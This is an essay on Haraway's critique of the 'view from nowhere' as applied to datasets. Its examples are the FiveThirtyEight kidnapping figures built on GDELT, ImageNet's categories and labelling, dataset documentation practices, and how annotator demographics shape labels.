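The last step, from partial perspective to god trick, needs a further condition. Haraway objected to claims that nobody can locate or call to account. A table headed "Street lamps that residents reported as broken, 2014" presents facts, but the reader can also see from the heading who reported them and when, and so can question them. Presenting a dataset as fact is a god trick only when the presentation hides or misstates where the facts came from.

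D'Ignazio and Klein use the term more loosely. They write that Haraway described data visualization, "in particular", as the god trick (p. 76). D'Ignazio and Bhargava (2020), in *Data visualization literacy*, likewise call Haraway's phrase about a gaze from nowhere the quintessential feminist critique of data visualization. The page they have in mind lists scanners, microscopes, satellites and cameras, but no charts or graphs. Haraway did not make this extension herself, but it is reasonable, because the pictures of Jupiter also began as numbers, and a bar chart turns numbers into a picture by steps that the reader does not see. It has since become common among specialists. *The god trick and the idea of infinite, technological vision*, a blog post about a workshop on data visualisation on the island of Lesbos, reports that everybody there kept citing the god trick, and connects Haraway's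 passage with machine vision instead.

Haraway's essay grew out of the commentary on Harding's book, and its attacks on inflated claims for technology are part of that dispute about objectivity. D'Ignazio and Klein are therefore wrong to write that the 1980s version of today's hype about big data led Haraway to propose situated knowledge (p. 153).

The looser usage matters most where D'Ignazio and Klein defend some god tricks (pp. 91–95). Their example is the 2017 map *Coming Home to Indigenous Place Names in Canada*. Margaret Pearce, a cartographer and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, spent fifteen months gathering place names from First Nations, Métis and Inuit communities. Her map shows the whole country without provincial borders or the usual cities. Pearce copied the paper size, fold, scale and projection of the government's own map so that hers would look just as authoritative.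 She also left out some information on purpose. Some communities did not want to share English translations of their names, and at a scale of 1:5,000,000 nobody can use the map to find the exact sites. Whenever someone wants to reproduce part of it, Pearce writes to the communities concerned to ask permission again.

D'Ignazio and Klein call this map a beneficial use of the god trick, but it hardly fits Haraway's definition, since a named person made it, named communities gave the names, and both can be asked about it. It does share the god trick's view from above. Haraway invited the confusion by joining the two ideas in one phrase, "the view from above, from nowhere", which she contrasted with the view from a body (p. 589) just before declaring that only the god trick is forbidden. A view from above need not be a view from nowhere, and her objection applies to an overview only if its makers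 cannot be found or questioned. The map does raise the question of who may control such material, which the book treats briefly. The reviewer in American Scientist (2021) wished that the book had paid more attention to Indigenous communities' authority over data about themselves.

### The kidnappings that were news reports

In the spring of 2014, the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight published two posts about kidnapping in Nigeria, a month after the armed group Boko Haram abducted 276 girls from a school in Chibok on April 14. D'Ignazio and Klein recount that the site put the number of kidnappings in 2013 at 3,608. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* gives the site's figure for the first four months of 2014 as 2,285. At that pace, the year would have ended with 6,855 kidnappings, nearly twice as many as in 2013.

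The figures came from the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, or GDELT. Its software reads news reports from around the world and records who did what, and where. For April 14 the database held 151 kidnappings in Nigeria, so the "hundreds" given in *Data Feminism* is too high. The software tries to merge reports of the same event, but journalists first put the number of girls taken at Chibok at more than 100, then 200, then 130, then 234. Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reprints the site's apology, which explained that conflicting reports can prevent the merging.

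Two more errors came from the way the software builds its records. When a report gave no location, GDELT placed the kidnapping at the centre of the country, so the central state of Kaduna stood out on the site's map as a danger spot. The number of news reports of every kind had also grown enormously since 1982, when the site's charts began. The Functional Art's *When plotting data, ask yourself* (2014) compares ignoring this growth to plotting salaries since 1950 without allowing for inflation. If, to use invented figures, the database held 20 kidnapping reports out of 1,000 in one year and 60 out of 3,000 in a later one, the count would have tripled, but the share would be 2% both times.

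The journalist, Mona Chalabi, later added a correction of this kind to the first post, but the conclusion still did not follow. A share of news reports measures how much press attention kidnapping gets, and that share can rise while kidnappings fall if, for instance, editors take an interest in a single case. OpenNews observed that readers would learn a good deal about the international media from the adjusted figures, but very little about kidnapping in Nigeria.

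The figures were inaccurate as a count of kidnappings. They may have been a fairly good count of press reports, but those reports were unrepresentative because they cluster where international agencies send journalists. OpenNews remarked that databases of this kind are weakest in places like northern Nigeria, where people need them most. The figures also reflected editors' value judgments about which abductions are news. If anyone had used the map to decide where to send help, the errors could have affected some people more than others.

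This was less obviously a god trick than D’Ignazio and Klein suggest. FiveThirtyEight printed the name of its source under the chart, so the claim had a location in Haraway’s sense. The source line helped Erin Simpson, a political scientist who knew the database well, to challenge the figures in public. The site’s mistake was to write "kidnappings" where, as its apology said, it should have written "media reports of kidnappings". D’Ignazio and Klein note elsewhere, following the visualization researchers Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, that a source line also makes readers more likely to believe a graphic (p. 82). The line that helped Simpson refute the figures would therefore also have encouraged other readers to trust them.

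### One jobs report, two charts

In October 2012, the US government reported that unemployment had fallen to 7.8% in September, from 8.1% in August. The *New York Times* drew two charts from the report, one as a Democrat might see it and one as a Republican might. The Democratic chart is a line with a thick blue arrow pointing down and a note that the drop was larger than expected. The Republican chart is a filled area with a reference line at 8%, which makes three years of high unemployment look like a solid block. D'Ignazio and Klein, who reproduce both charts (pp. 78–82), conclude that "neither graphic is neutral, but both graphics are factual".

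They are right, provided that "neutral" means free of value judgments. Both charts are accurate, but each draws attention to the part of the record that one party would like voters to remember, and readers who saw only one might vote differently as a result. The newspaper drew the pair to show how much the framing matters, so it did not perform a god trick. But as D'Ignazio and Klein point out, the paper could have run either chart alone, and few readers would have thought to question it.

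The two charts use the same numbers, however, so the example is only about charts. To test the claim about data, one has to look at the unemployment rate itself. Roughly, American statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job, could take one, and have looked for one in the past four weeks. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the number who are either working or unemployed. In an invented town of 100 adults, where 60 have jobs, 6 are looking and 34 are doing neither, the rate is 6 / 66, or 9.1%. If two of the six give up looking, the rate falls to 4 / 64, or 6.3%, even though nobody has found work.

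This definition involves a judgment about whose lack of work counts in the headline rate. It is defensible for measuring how many people are competing for jobs now, but much less suitable for measuring how many have lost hope. The statisticians publish the definition, along with other rates that include people who have stopped looking. The dataset therefore gives a partial view from a location that anyone can look up.

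### A thermometer log

A temperature record seems like the hardest case for the argument that data are not neutral. Suppose a volunteer in a small town visits a thermometer at five every afternoon, writes down the highest temperature since the last visit, and resets the instrument. On Monday the volunteer writes down a high of 33°C and resets the thermometer while it is still 32°C outside. Cold air arrives overnight, and on Tuesday the temperature never gets above 24°C. But on Tuesday afternoon the thermometer shows 32°C, the temperature just after Monday's reset, so the log has two hot days when the town had only one.

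If the volunteer had taken the reading at seven in the morning, the hot afternoon would have counted once, but a cold dawn might have counted twice. During the twentieth century, many American volunteers did move from afternoon to morning readings. The change made the country seem to cool, and climatologists now correct the records for it.

Even here, people made the data for a purpose and made choices that the weather did not determine. The log is a partial perspective, and the choices also reflect a position, if that includes the volunteer's working hours. But calling the log a product of unequal social relations would be a stretch, because a volunteer of a different sex, race or class would have read the same number at five o'clock on Tuesday. If the volunteer wrote the hour of the reading at the top of the page, a stranger could correct the log decades later. For most uses, the log is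 free of value judgments in any sense worth arguing about.

Accurate data can still have unequal effects. Suppose a city uses a thermometer at its airport, which is on open, breezy ground, to decide when to issue heat warnings. Tenants on the top floors of brick buildings downtown will be in danger before any warning comes. The inequality comes from the decision to use the airport's temperature for the whole city, not from any error in the readings.

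### What measurement theory already catches

Critics may fairly ask what this adds to ordinary care with sources. The statistician Thomas Lumley saw what was wrong with the Nigerian map without using a theory of situated knowledge. In *One of the things social media is good for* (2014), he told journalists to validate their data, since a figure isn't true just because somebody has put it on a map.

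Social scientists have a more exact version of this advice, which Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought to machine learning in their 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness*. Researchers often want to measure something they cannot observe directly, such as a person's creditworthiness, which is called a construct. They infer its value from things they can observe, and construct validity is the degree to which the result captures what they meant to measure. They can check this by comparing the measure with other evidence about the same construct, or by testing whether it varies with things that should be irrelevant.

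The kidnapping figures fail both checks. They rose with the volume of news, and they conflicted with what specialists knew. Insurgents in the Niger Delta had used kidnapping in the 2000s much more than Boko Haram did, but the chart showed far lower numbers for those years than for 2014. Someone trained in measurement would have stopped the story without having read Haraway.

D'Ignazio and Klein partly agree. They write that FiveThirtyEight deserved its lesson in verification, but that the lack of context remains a larger issue (p. 152). GDELT's documentation left outsiders unsure whether the database counted events or reports, and gave no guidance on which questions it could answer. The GDELT Project's *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014), posted on May 7, even praised the first story as a "great timeline analysis". These are reasons for better documentation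 and less salesmanship, which a student of measurement would also recommend.

The argument from situated knowledge has more to contribute when people disagree about the construct itself. Researchers can check whether they have counted kidnappings well only after somebody has decided what a kidnapping is. If soldiers hold a young man for months without charge, his family and the army will probably disagree about whether he was kidnapped. Jacobs and Wallach recognise that people contest the meaning of fairness, and they include the consequences of using a measure among the things to check, but they do not say whose understanding should count. Haraway's questions about whom one sees with, and for what, bear on that choice. The Emerson students used a standard validity check when they compared campus figures with anonymous surveys, but to learn why the official numbers were low, they had to think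 of asking survivors, who could explain it.

### A claim that is true of all data

If every dataset is a partial perspective, calling one partial is no reason to prefer another. Ciston (2025), in a guide for people who work with machine learning datasets, writes that training datasets "can never be neutral", but this does not help an engineer choose between two of them.

One reply is that the claim is meant to refute people who believe that some datasets have no perspective, not to rank datasets. But it is unclear how many people believe this. Project DISCO's *Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth*, a response to Crawford, makes this objection in its title, and adds that people discriminate and big data does not. The title exaggerates, because D'Ignazio and Klein quote Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who wrote in 2008 that "the numbers speak for themselves" (p. 155), and GDELT's description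 of itself as a catalogue of human behaviour and beliefs in every country. But Anderson was writing to provoke and GDELT was advertising, so an argument that refuted only them would not be worth much.

Datasets differ in where their limits lie, whether their makers state them, and whether the limits affect the question at hand. K4R Observatory and FiveThirtyEight, which used GDELT's records, both drew on news reports of kidnapping in Nigeria. The Observatory begins by telling its users that its figures are media-reported and "not a census of true incidence". The warning does not make the data less partial, but it makes readers much less likely to misuse them. Neither dataset is better for every purpose. GDELT's records could suit a study of press attention, but neither dataset is enough on its own for planning patrols.

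The objection does succeed against the common practice of criticising a dataset only on the grounds that people made it and made choices in doing so. Those facts alone don't show that anything is wrong with it. A critic has to name a choice, say in what sense it makes the data less neutral, and show how it affects some use of the data.

### Data as evidence for somebody

According to Ciston, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli holds that the same item may be data for one person and not for another, depending on who uses it, how and for what purpose. For Leonelli, data are products of research that people collect, store and pass on so that somebody can use them as evidence for a claim.

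On this view, a GDELT record of April 14 becomes data about kidnapping or about the press only when somebody uses it to support a claim, and it supports a claim about the press much better. The question of whether the file is neutral is therefore incomplete until one specifies the claim. This explains why the airport thermometer's readings are good evidence about the airport and poor evidence about a top-floor flat. The view also avoids the charge of triviality, since it ranks data by how well they support a particular claim, and this varies a great deal.

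The relational view still has to account for the people who made a dataset, because they limit what it can be evidence for. As Ciston points out, a study that photographs faces with infrared cameras will record heat but not eye colour. Colleges that discouraged survivors from reporting left gaps that no later user can fill from the colleges' files. Whether those limits matter depends on the user's question.

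The two accounts lead to different advice. If a dataset's perspective comes from its making, its makers can describe that perspective once, when they release it, which completes much of the task. If the perspective depends on use, every new user has to consider it again, because the makers could not have foreseen every question. The Nigerian case favours the second account. Even if GDELT's staff had documented every step by which their software processes the news, a journalist who wanted to count kidnappings would still have had to ask whether news reports were the right thing to count.

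## Image datasets: who chose the pictures and the categories

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted into some 20,000 categories, to train and test programs that recognise objects. It held more than 3 million labelled images when they announced it in 2009, while the collections that most people in computer vision then used held tens of thousands, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet's makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers (theirs had 60 million), and most of the field soon took up the method. The contest data became the standard benchmark, a fixed dataset on which researchers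 compare their models, and researchers usually mean this subset when they say "ImageNet".

A dataset of photographs is close to Haraway's original subject. ImageNet's makers described in papers and talks how they built it, so others can trace a category from the first decision to the last.

### How ImageNet got its trout

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who led the project, told the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every word. Li decided to collect hundreds of pictures for each word, and said the result would "map out the entire world of objects". WordNet defines trout as "any of various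 game and food fishes" of cool fresh waters. That is accurate, but it describes the fish as an angler or a cook would, while a biologist would have started with the family it belongs to.

For the ImageNet contest, the organisers cut the categories to 1,000, more than 100 of which are dog breeds, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They wanted to find out whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the skewed categories as an example of researchers' wider habit of building datasets around their own sense of which technical problems are hard. According to *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, the choice of categories in six well-known vision datasets, including ImageNet, also depended on expected applications and on which pictures people could download. It favoured things that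 words describe unambiguously.

ImageNet's makers searched the web for each category's words, adding translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to widen the results. The searches could return only pictures that somebody had taken and put online. People tend to photograph trout they have just caught, so the pictures link trout with fishing trophies, and lobsters with dinner, as *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) points out. Most of the photographers also lived in a few countries. Shreya Shankar and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and other scholars have put the combined share from China and India at about 3%. The pictures also reflect when they were taken, and many mobile phones photographed in the late 2000s had buttons.

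Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them. The team first employed undergraduates, until one member, Jia Deng, calculated that the work would take them 19 years. It then turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. The workers could only confirm or deny that a picture showed, say, a trout, and the team kept the picture if enough of them agreed. They came from far more places than the undergraduates, but they could not add a category or say that the word was a poor fit.

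Even the narrow task of checking whether a picture fits a category affected which pictures ImageNet kept. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt the dataset by choosing pictures from their captions alone. Within a category, ImageNet's pictures resembled one another much more than the new ones did, and models trained on ImageNet performed significantly worse on the rebuilt set. The likely reason is that people who have to decide quickly whether a picture shows a trout keep the ones that look like a trout in a textbook, while choosing by caption also keeps pictures in which the trout is hard to recognise.

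Each picture also has one recorded label. In the contest, a model got a picture right if that label was among its five guesses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of a dog sitting in a street, for which a model might guess two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are plausible, but the contest would count an error if the recorded label were something else. By one estimate cited there, about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels. The ground truth for such a picture is largely the word somebody was searching for when they found it.

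### What the makers wrote and said

For their history of ImageNet, Denton and colleagues examined fifteen texts, including research papers, slides, recorded talks and news reports, most of them by or about ImageNet's makers. This study was part of a programme they had set out a year earlier in *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) to examine whose values shape the choice of data. In one talk, Li showed what an undergraduate had written after seeing a picture for a fraction of a second, and told a laughing audience that the student was "not special". Denton and colleagues infer from this and similar remarks that the makers assumed everybody sees in the same way. On that assumption, it made sense to treat workers as interchangeable and to settle disagreements by majority. The makers published neither what the workers were paid nor who they were.

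Denton and colleagues call ImageNet "a technical instantiation" of Haraway's god trick, citing page 581. They have good reason to say that ImageNet's makers assumed a worker's background did not affect the labels, since the makers would presumably have recorded it otherwise. The charge of a god trick is harder to support against the dataset itself, because ImageNet has named makers and a published procedure, and Denton and colleagues praise the makers for documenting their work better than many others in the field. The charge fits the boast about "the entire world of objects" much better. It also fits what Denton and colleagues call naturalization, in which users become so familiar with a dataset that they stop asking how it was made, as the doctors did with the men-only list of warning signs.

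This kind of history has limits as evidence. Denton and colleagues left out texts by the workers because few exist, so their history shows how the makers talked about ImageNet but not how the workers looked at pictures. They write that ImageNet's view largely reflects "a white, Western, male gaze", and cite a few associations as evidence, such as bikinis with women and sports with men. Their fifteen texts could not show whether a model trained on ImageNet makes more mistakes for some people than for others.

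In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) studied vision datasets more widely. From about 500 datasets, they sampled 114 publications describing 113 of them, asked the same set of questions of each publication, and looked for common themes. They concluded that the publications' authors favoured efficiency over care, universality over context, work on models over work on data, and impartiality over positionality. Favouring impartiality meant that these authors wrote as if the people who gathered and labelled the data had not influenced it, and so told readers little about them. A paper might typically report three votes per picture and a majority rule, but not where the voters lived or what instructions they had.

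Scheuerman and colleagues call this stance the "view from nowhere", citing Haraway. Their complaint is narrower than the god-trick charge against ImageNet, and easier to act on, because an author can supply the missing facts. Some authors may leave out the annotators only because conferences limit the length of papers and everybody else does the same. Impartiality and positionality needn't conflict, since a team can collect three independent votes and also publish who cast them.

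### Removing people

About 2,800 of ImageNet's categories were kinds of people, and some of them were cruel. In September 2019, Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen released ImageNet Roulette, an app that applied these categories, including "Bad Person", "Drug Addict" and "Convict", to pictures of faces. The words came from WordNet, like the rest of ImageNet's categories. A dictionary should contain insults, since people use them and readers look them up, but they are a problem in a collection that needs photographs for every noun, because somebody's face has to illustrate "convict". In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) traced the same inheritance in ImageNet and in Tiny Images, another large collection with categories from WordNet. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it after Birhane's audit.

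Five days after the app's release, ImageNet's makers removed about half of the images of people. In a 2020 paper, Kaiyu Yang, Li and colleagues described how they had reviewed 2,832 categories of people and judged 1,593 unsafe, because the word was a slur or could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph. They then asked workers to rate how easily each of the remaining 1,239 words called up an image, and only 158 passed. People can recognise a rock climber by sight, but not a philanthropist. Yang and colleagues also proposed balancing the gender, age and skin colour of the people shown in each category.

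They did not rely on Haraway, but they agreed with her readers on two of the causes, WordNet's dated vocabulary and the attempt to illustrate every word in it. The removal was an improvement, but it hardly affected the data people used most, the contest's 1,000 categories, which included only three kinds of people (scuba diver, baseball player and bridegroom). In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) object to the whole practice of sorting people into fixed kinds by how they look, which they call automated essentialism. The bridegroom category supports their objection. The word is inoffensive and easy to picture, but grooms look different in different places, and Shankar and colleagues found that a classifier recognised grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less consistently than grooms from the United States and Australia.

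### Soap in Nepal

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested six publicly available recognition systems, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a worldwide collection that records each family's monthly income. The researchers compared the systems' answers with the items' names. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for items from the United States. One system identified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

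A gap like this doesn't by itself show that the training data caused it. Poorer homes may be darker or more crowded, and a small object on a cluttered shelf is hard to recognise in any home. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the gap changes.

Megan Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 vision models in 2023 and found accuracy gaps of 7 to 20 points between regions of the world, even in models trained on enormous collections from the web. When they retrained only the last layer of a model on a more representative set of pictures, the gap shrank by more than two-thirds. Retraining would not have helped if the photographs had simply been too poor to read. In *No Filter* (2024), Angéline Pouget and colleagues examined the common practice of training only on pictures with English captions, which engineers treat as routine cleaning.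 This filter made models worse at recognising objects from poorer homes, but the filtered models scored better on popular tests based on ImageNet, so the tests did not reveal the loss.

These are the strongest results for the view that a dataset's location affects what a model can do. They all concern models from 2024 or earlier, and the gap may be smaller in the best models of late 2026. Dollar Street also has a location, since a Swedish foundation, Gapminder, organised it and chose which items to photograph. If a family cleans its teeth with a twig, someone still has to decide whether a picture of the twig belongs under "toothbrush".

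### Scores that fall and rankings that hold

There is also good evidence that some results hold up very well on new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to make a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for uploads from about the same period, and hired workers on the same website as before, with the same instructions. When they ran dozens of existing models on the new set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which the team equates with losing about five years of progress.

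The order of the models barely changed. The model that had come first was now third, and the one that had come fourth was first. AlexNet, Krizhevsky's 2012 winner, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. Across the models, the new score was close to 1.11 times the old one, minus 20.2 points. For a model that scored 78.3% on the old test, the formula gives 66.7%, and the actual score was 67.0%.

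The fall in scores also supports critics of the idea that data are neutral. Recht and colleagues got the original accuracies back almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. Stricter or looser filtering can therefore change scores as much as several years of apparent progress did. A claim that a program recognises 83% of objects needs the qualification "in pictures selected like these".

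Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it at the same scale. It has 1,000 categories with 1,000 examples each. None of the categories occurs in ImageNet, and they are deliberately arbitrary ("cleats" and "batter" are two). Software labelled all the pictures by comparing their captions on the web with dictionary definitions and keeping the closest matches, so many labels are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures (the designs of models before any training) from scratch on the new data, with the same number of attempts at tuning the settings of each.

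The nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, and their relative gains were nearly the same. Accuracy rises from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best model on ImageNet, and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot, a ratio of about 1.5 in both cases. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that scale and diversity may be all that makes ImageNet special as a benchmark, and that a very different dataset could have led researchers to the same improvements.

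This result is a serious problem for the view that ImageNet's categories and careful labels determined which architectures researchers favoured, because the same designs came out ahead without dog breeds, Flickr searches or workers. It does not conflict with the household tests, because models can keep the same ranking while the gap between rich and poor homes grows. Suppose an old model recognises 40% of items from rich homes and 35% from poor ones, and a new model recognises 80% and 65%. The new model is better for both groups, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 15. Richards and colleagues found this pattern in real models, with a regional gap more than three times as large in the best models as in the weakest.

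In the ImageNot experiment, the ranking of architectures carried over from one dataset to the other. An architecture has seen no pictures until somebody trains it, so it may well not favor particular subjects. A trained model keeps what it learned from a particular collection, and rankings of trained models are less stable. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among ready-trained models that link pictures with text, found that a ranking based on ImageNet did not reflect how the order changed from one dataset to another. Pouget's English-only filter likewise improved results on one kind of test and worsened them on another.

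The ImageNot result also has limits. Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential architectures, which became influential largely by doing well on ImageNet. A design that would have excelled on ImageNot but failed on ImageNet would probably have gone unpublished, so it could not have been among the nine. The two datasets also share WordNet nouns, English definitions, pictures from the web and the rule of one label per picture. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves warn against extending their finding from comparisons between models to the scores as measures of what a model can do. A company that wants to know how often its app will recognise soap in Nepal needs the score rather than the comparison.

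### Datasheets, data statements and curation

If a dataset's limits affect some uses and not others, its makers can help by writing them down. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the makers answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses it suits and who maintains it. Ciston describes the datasheet as a way to help people choose the right dataset, and Gebru and colleagues also wanted the makers to reflect as they answered. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text datasets. These describe the language variety, the speakers and the annotators, so that readers can judge whom a result may apply to.

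Both remedies are close to what Haraway asked for, since they give a claim a location and name someone to answer for it. A datasheet for ImageNet would have included a question about what the workers earned, which the dataset's makers never disclosed. But people can only fill in a datasheet with what they know. The makers probably couldn't have reported how many of their pictures came from India, because the search engines didn't provide that information. Shankar's team needed a separate study to estimate it.

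Susan Leavy, Eugenia Siapera and Barry O'Sullivan focus on choosing data, before there is a dataset to document. In *Ethical Data Curation for AI* (2021), they draw on feminist epistemology and critical theories of race to propose principles for curators. They say curators should treat the knowledge in their data as something people made in particular social conditions, include the knowledge of people whom others have ignored, examine the theories behind their categories, and remember that their own work affects what people know. For a collection of household objects, this could mean asking families in Kathmandu what they keep beside the washbasin before fixing the list of categories, since a datasheet written afterwards could only record the omission.

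The principles cover what a curator should consider, but not whom to ask first or when to stop asking. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes design workshops from 2021 that tried a related approach. On one day, the researchers introduced situated knowledges, then had participants examine the standpoint of their own profession and ask which communities they felt accountable to. They report that the discussion moved from fairness towards justice. The participants were designing imaginary systems, so the workshops can't show whether the method produces a better dataset. The retraining by Richards and colleagues does show that more representative pictures can narrow a gap, whatever the theory behind collecting them.

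### Whether anyone fills in the forms

Documentation has become common where it is part of publishing. Ciston notes that leading conferences and journals increasingly require critical attention to data. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards, short descriptions similar to datasheets, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing machine learning datasets. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or the makers of popular datasets may have more time to write. Only 2.1% of the text in the popular datasets' cards was in the section on considerations for using the data, which is meant to cover social impact, biases and limitations.

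Marco Rondina and colleagues (2023) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets from four such websites against a list of facts that a user would need. The worst gaps concerned how people had collected and processed the data. Users can easily find the number of files and their format, which they could have worked out for themselves, but the facts that would situate the dataset are often missing. Leaving a section empty can't be excused as a matter of taste, though filling it in doesn't guarantee that it will be useful.

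Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet. The participants had trouble working out what a stranger to their data would need to know, and they did not connect the questions with the harms the questions are supposed to prevent. Karen Boyd (2021) tested whether datasheets help the people who use a dataset. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked on it. The eleven who also had a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. The experiment was small and the datasheet was carefully written, so it shows what good documentation can do for an engineer who reads it, but most cards on Hugging Face are not that good.

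## Labels and the people who give them

When three cardiologists disagree about an electrocardiogram, a later blood test can show which of them was right, but there is no such test for whether a comment is offensive. Companies that moderate websites therefore pay annotators to label comments, and usually keep the label that most of them chose.

The word "offensive" is also less clear than "heart attack". It could mean that a comment offends most readers, that it offends the people it is about, or that it breaks a written rule. Paul Röttger and colleagues argued in 2022 that the makers of a dataset should decide in advance what they want from annotators. Disagreement is information if they want people's own opinions, but a mistake if they want people to apply a rulebook. A company that collects opinions but records only the majority's gets a column of "offensive" and "not offensive" that looks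 just like a column of blood test results. This resembles Haraway's god trick, because the column doesn't show whom the company asked or who took offence.

### A joke about group B

Suppose a company shows a joke about group B to 100 annotators, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. If 16 people in group A (20%) and 14 in group B (70%) call it offensive, that is 30 out of 100, so the majority label is "not offensive". The label is an accurate record of the vote, but a moderator who takes it as a fact about the joke will miss that most of the annotators from group B found it offensive.

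Balancing the pool would not be enough to change the label. With 50 annotators from each group, 10 from group A and 35 from group B would object, or 45%, so the label would still be "not offensive". Group B would have to make up more than 60% of the pool for the label to change. The label therefore depends on the voting rule as well as the mix of annotators. If the company flags every comment that at least 40% of annotators find offensive, the joke gets through with the first pool but is flagged with the balanced one. If it flags every comment that a majority of either group finds offensive, the joke is flagged with both pools. But this rule gives each group a veto over what everybody can read, and somebody has to decide which groups get one.

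Most projects use far fewer than 100 annotators per item, and three is common. If the company picks three people at random from the first pool for each joke, there is a 51% chance that none belongs to group B, so about half the jokes about group B would be labelled only by group A. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, point out that this happens in real datasets. The annotators as a whole may resemble the population, while many texts are labelled only by members of the largest groups.

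Despite the gap between 20% and 70%, group membership explains only a small part of the differences between individual labels. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the average label is 0.3, and the variance, a measure of how much the labels differ, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference between the groups contributes 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.04. Group membership therefore explains about 19% of the variance, and the other 81% is disagreement among people in the same group. Someone guessing each annotator's label without knowing the groups would say "not offensive" every time and be right about 70 of the 100 people. Knowing the groups would raise that to 78.

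### Whose judgments the labels match

The example assumes that groups differ. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do by asking new people to judge 300 everyday actions from Social Chemistry, a dataset of judgments about how acceptable people find such actions, and 300 texts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries gave 16,299 judgments through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves. For each demographic group, the team averaged the judgments of each item and calculated the correlation between those averages and the dataset's labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation.

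For Dynahate, the correlation was 0.70 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, and between 0.32 and 0.47 for every other region. For Social Chemistry, it was 0.76 for English-speaking countries, 0.54 for African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 for Latin America. Santy and colleagues concluded that the datasets best match the judgments of Western, White, college-educated and younger people. For Social Chemistry, "English-speaking" would fit better than "Western", since the correlation was 0.75 for countries with a Confucian tradition and only 0.65 for Protestant Europe.

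Some of the gap probably comes from the size of the groups. People from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 judgments of the 300 actions, or about 28 per action, while people from Latin America gave 281, or fewer than one per action. A single judgment is less reliable than an average of 28, because one person's quirks and mistakes aren't averaged out, and this random variation pulls a correlation towards zero. Group size can't explain the whole gap, because people from the Baltic countries gave only 140 judgments and the correlation for their group was still 0.73.

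Santy and colleagues attribute the pattern to the positionality of the researchers who built the datasets, but they did not observe those researchers. They also found that each dataset tends to match people who resemble its original annotators, so the annotators alone could explain the pattern.

### Raters, experts and 21 chatbots

A study can avoid the problem of group size by having every rater judge every item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming to balance them by age and by race and ethnicity. All of them read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers, and answered 16 questions about each. If a rater answered "yes" to at least one question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

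The team removed 19 raters for signs of low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This was sensible, though a rater who sincerely thought all 350 conversations unsafe would look the same in the data as one who wasn't reading. The remaining 104 disagreed a lot, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard index of reliability, and White raters by two simpler measures, including the share of a group that chose its most popular answer.

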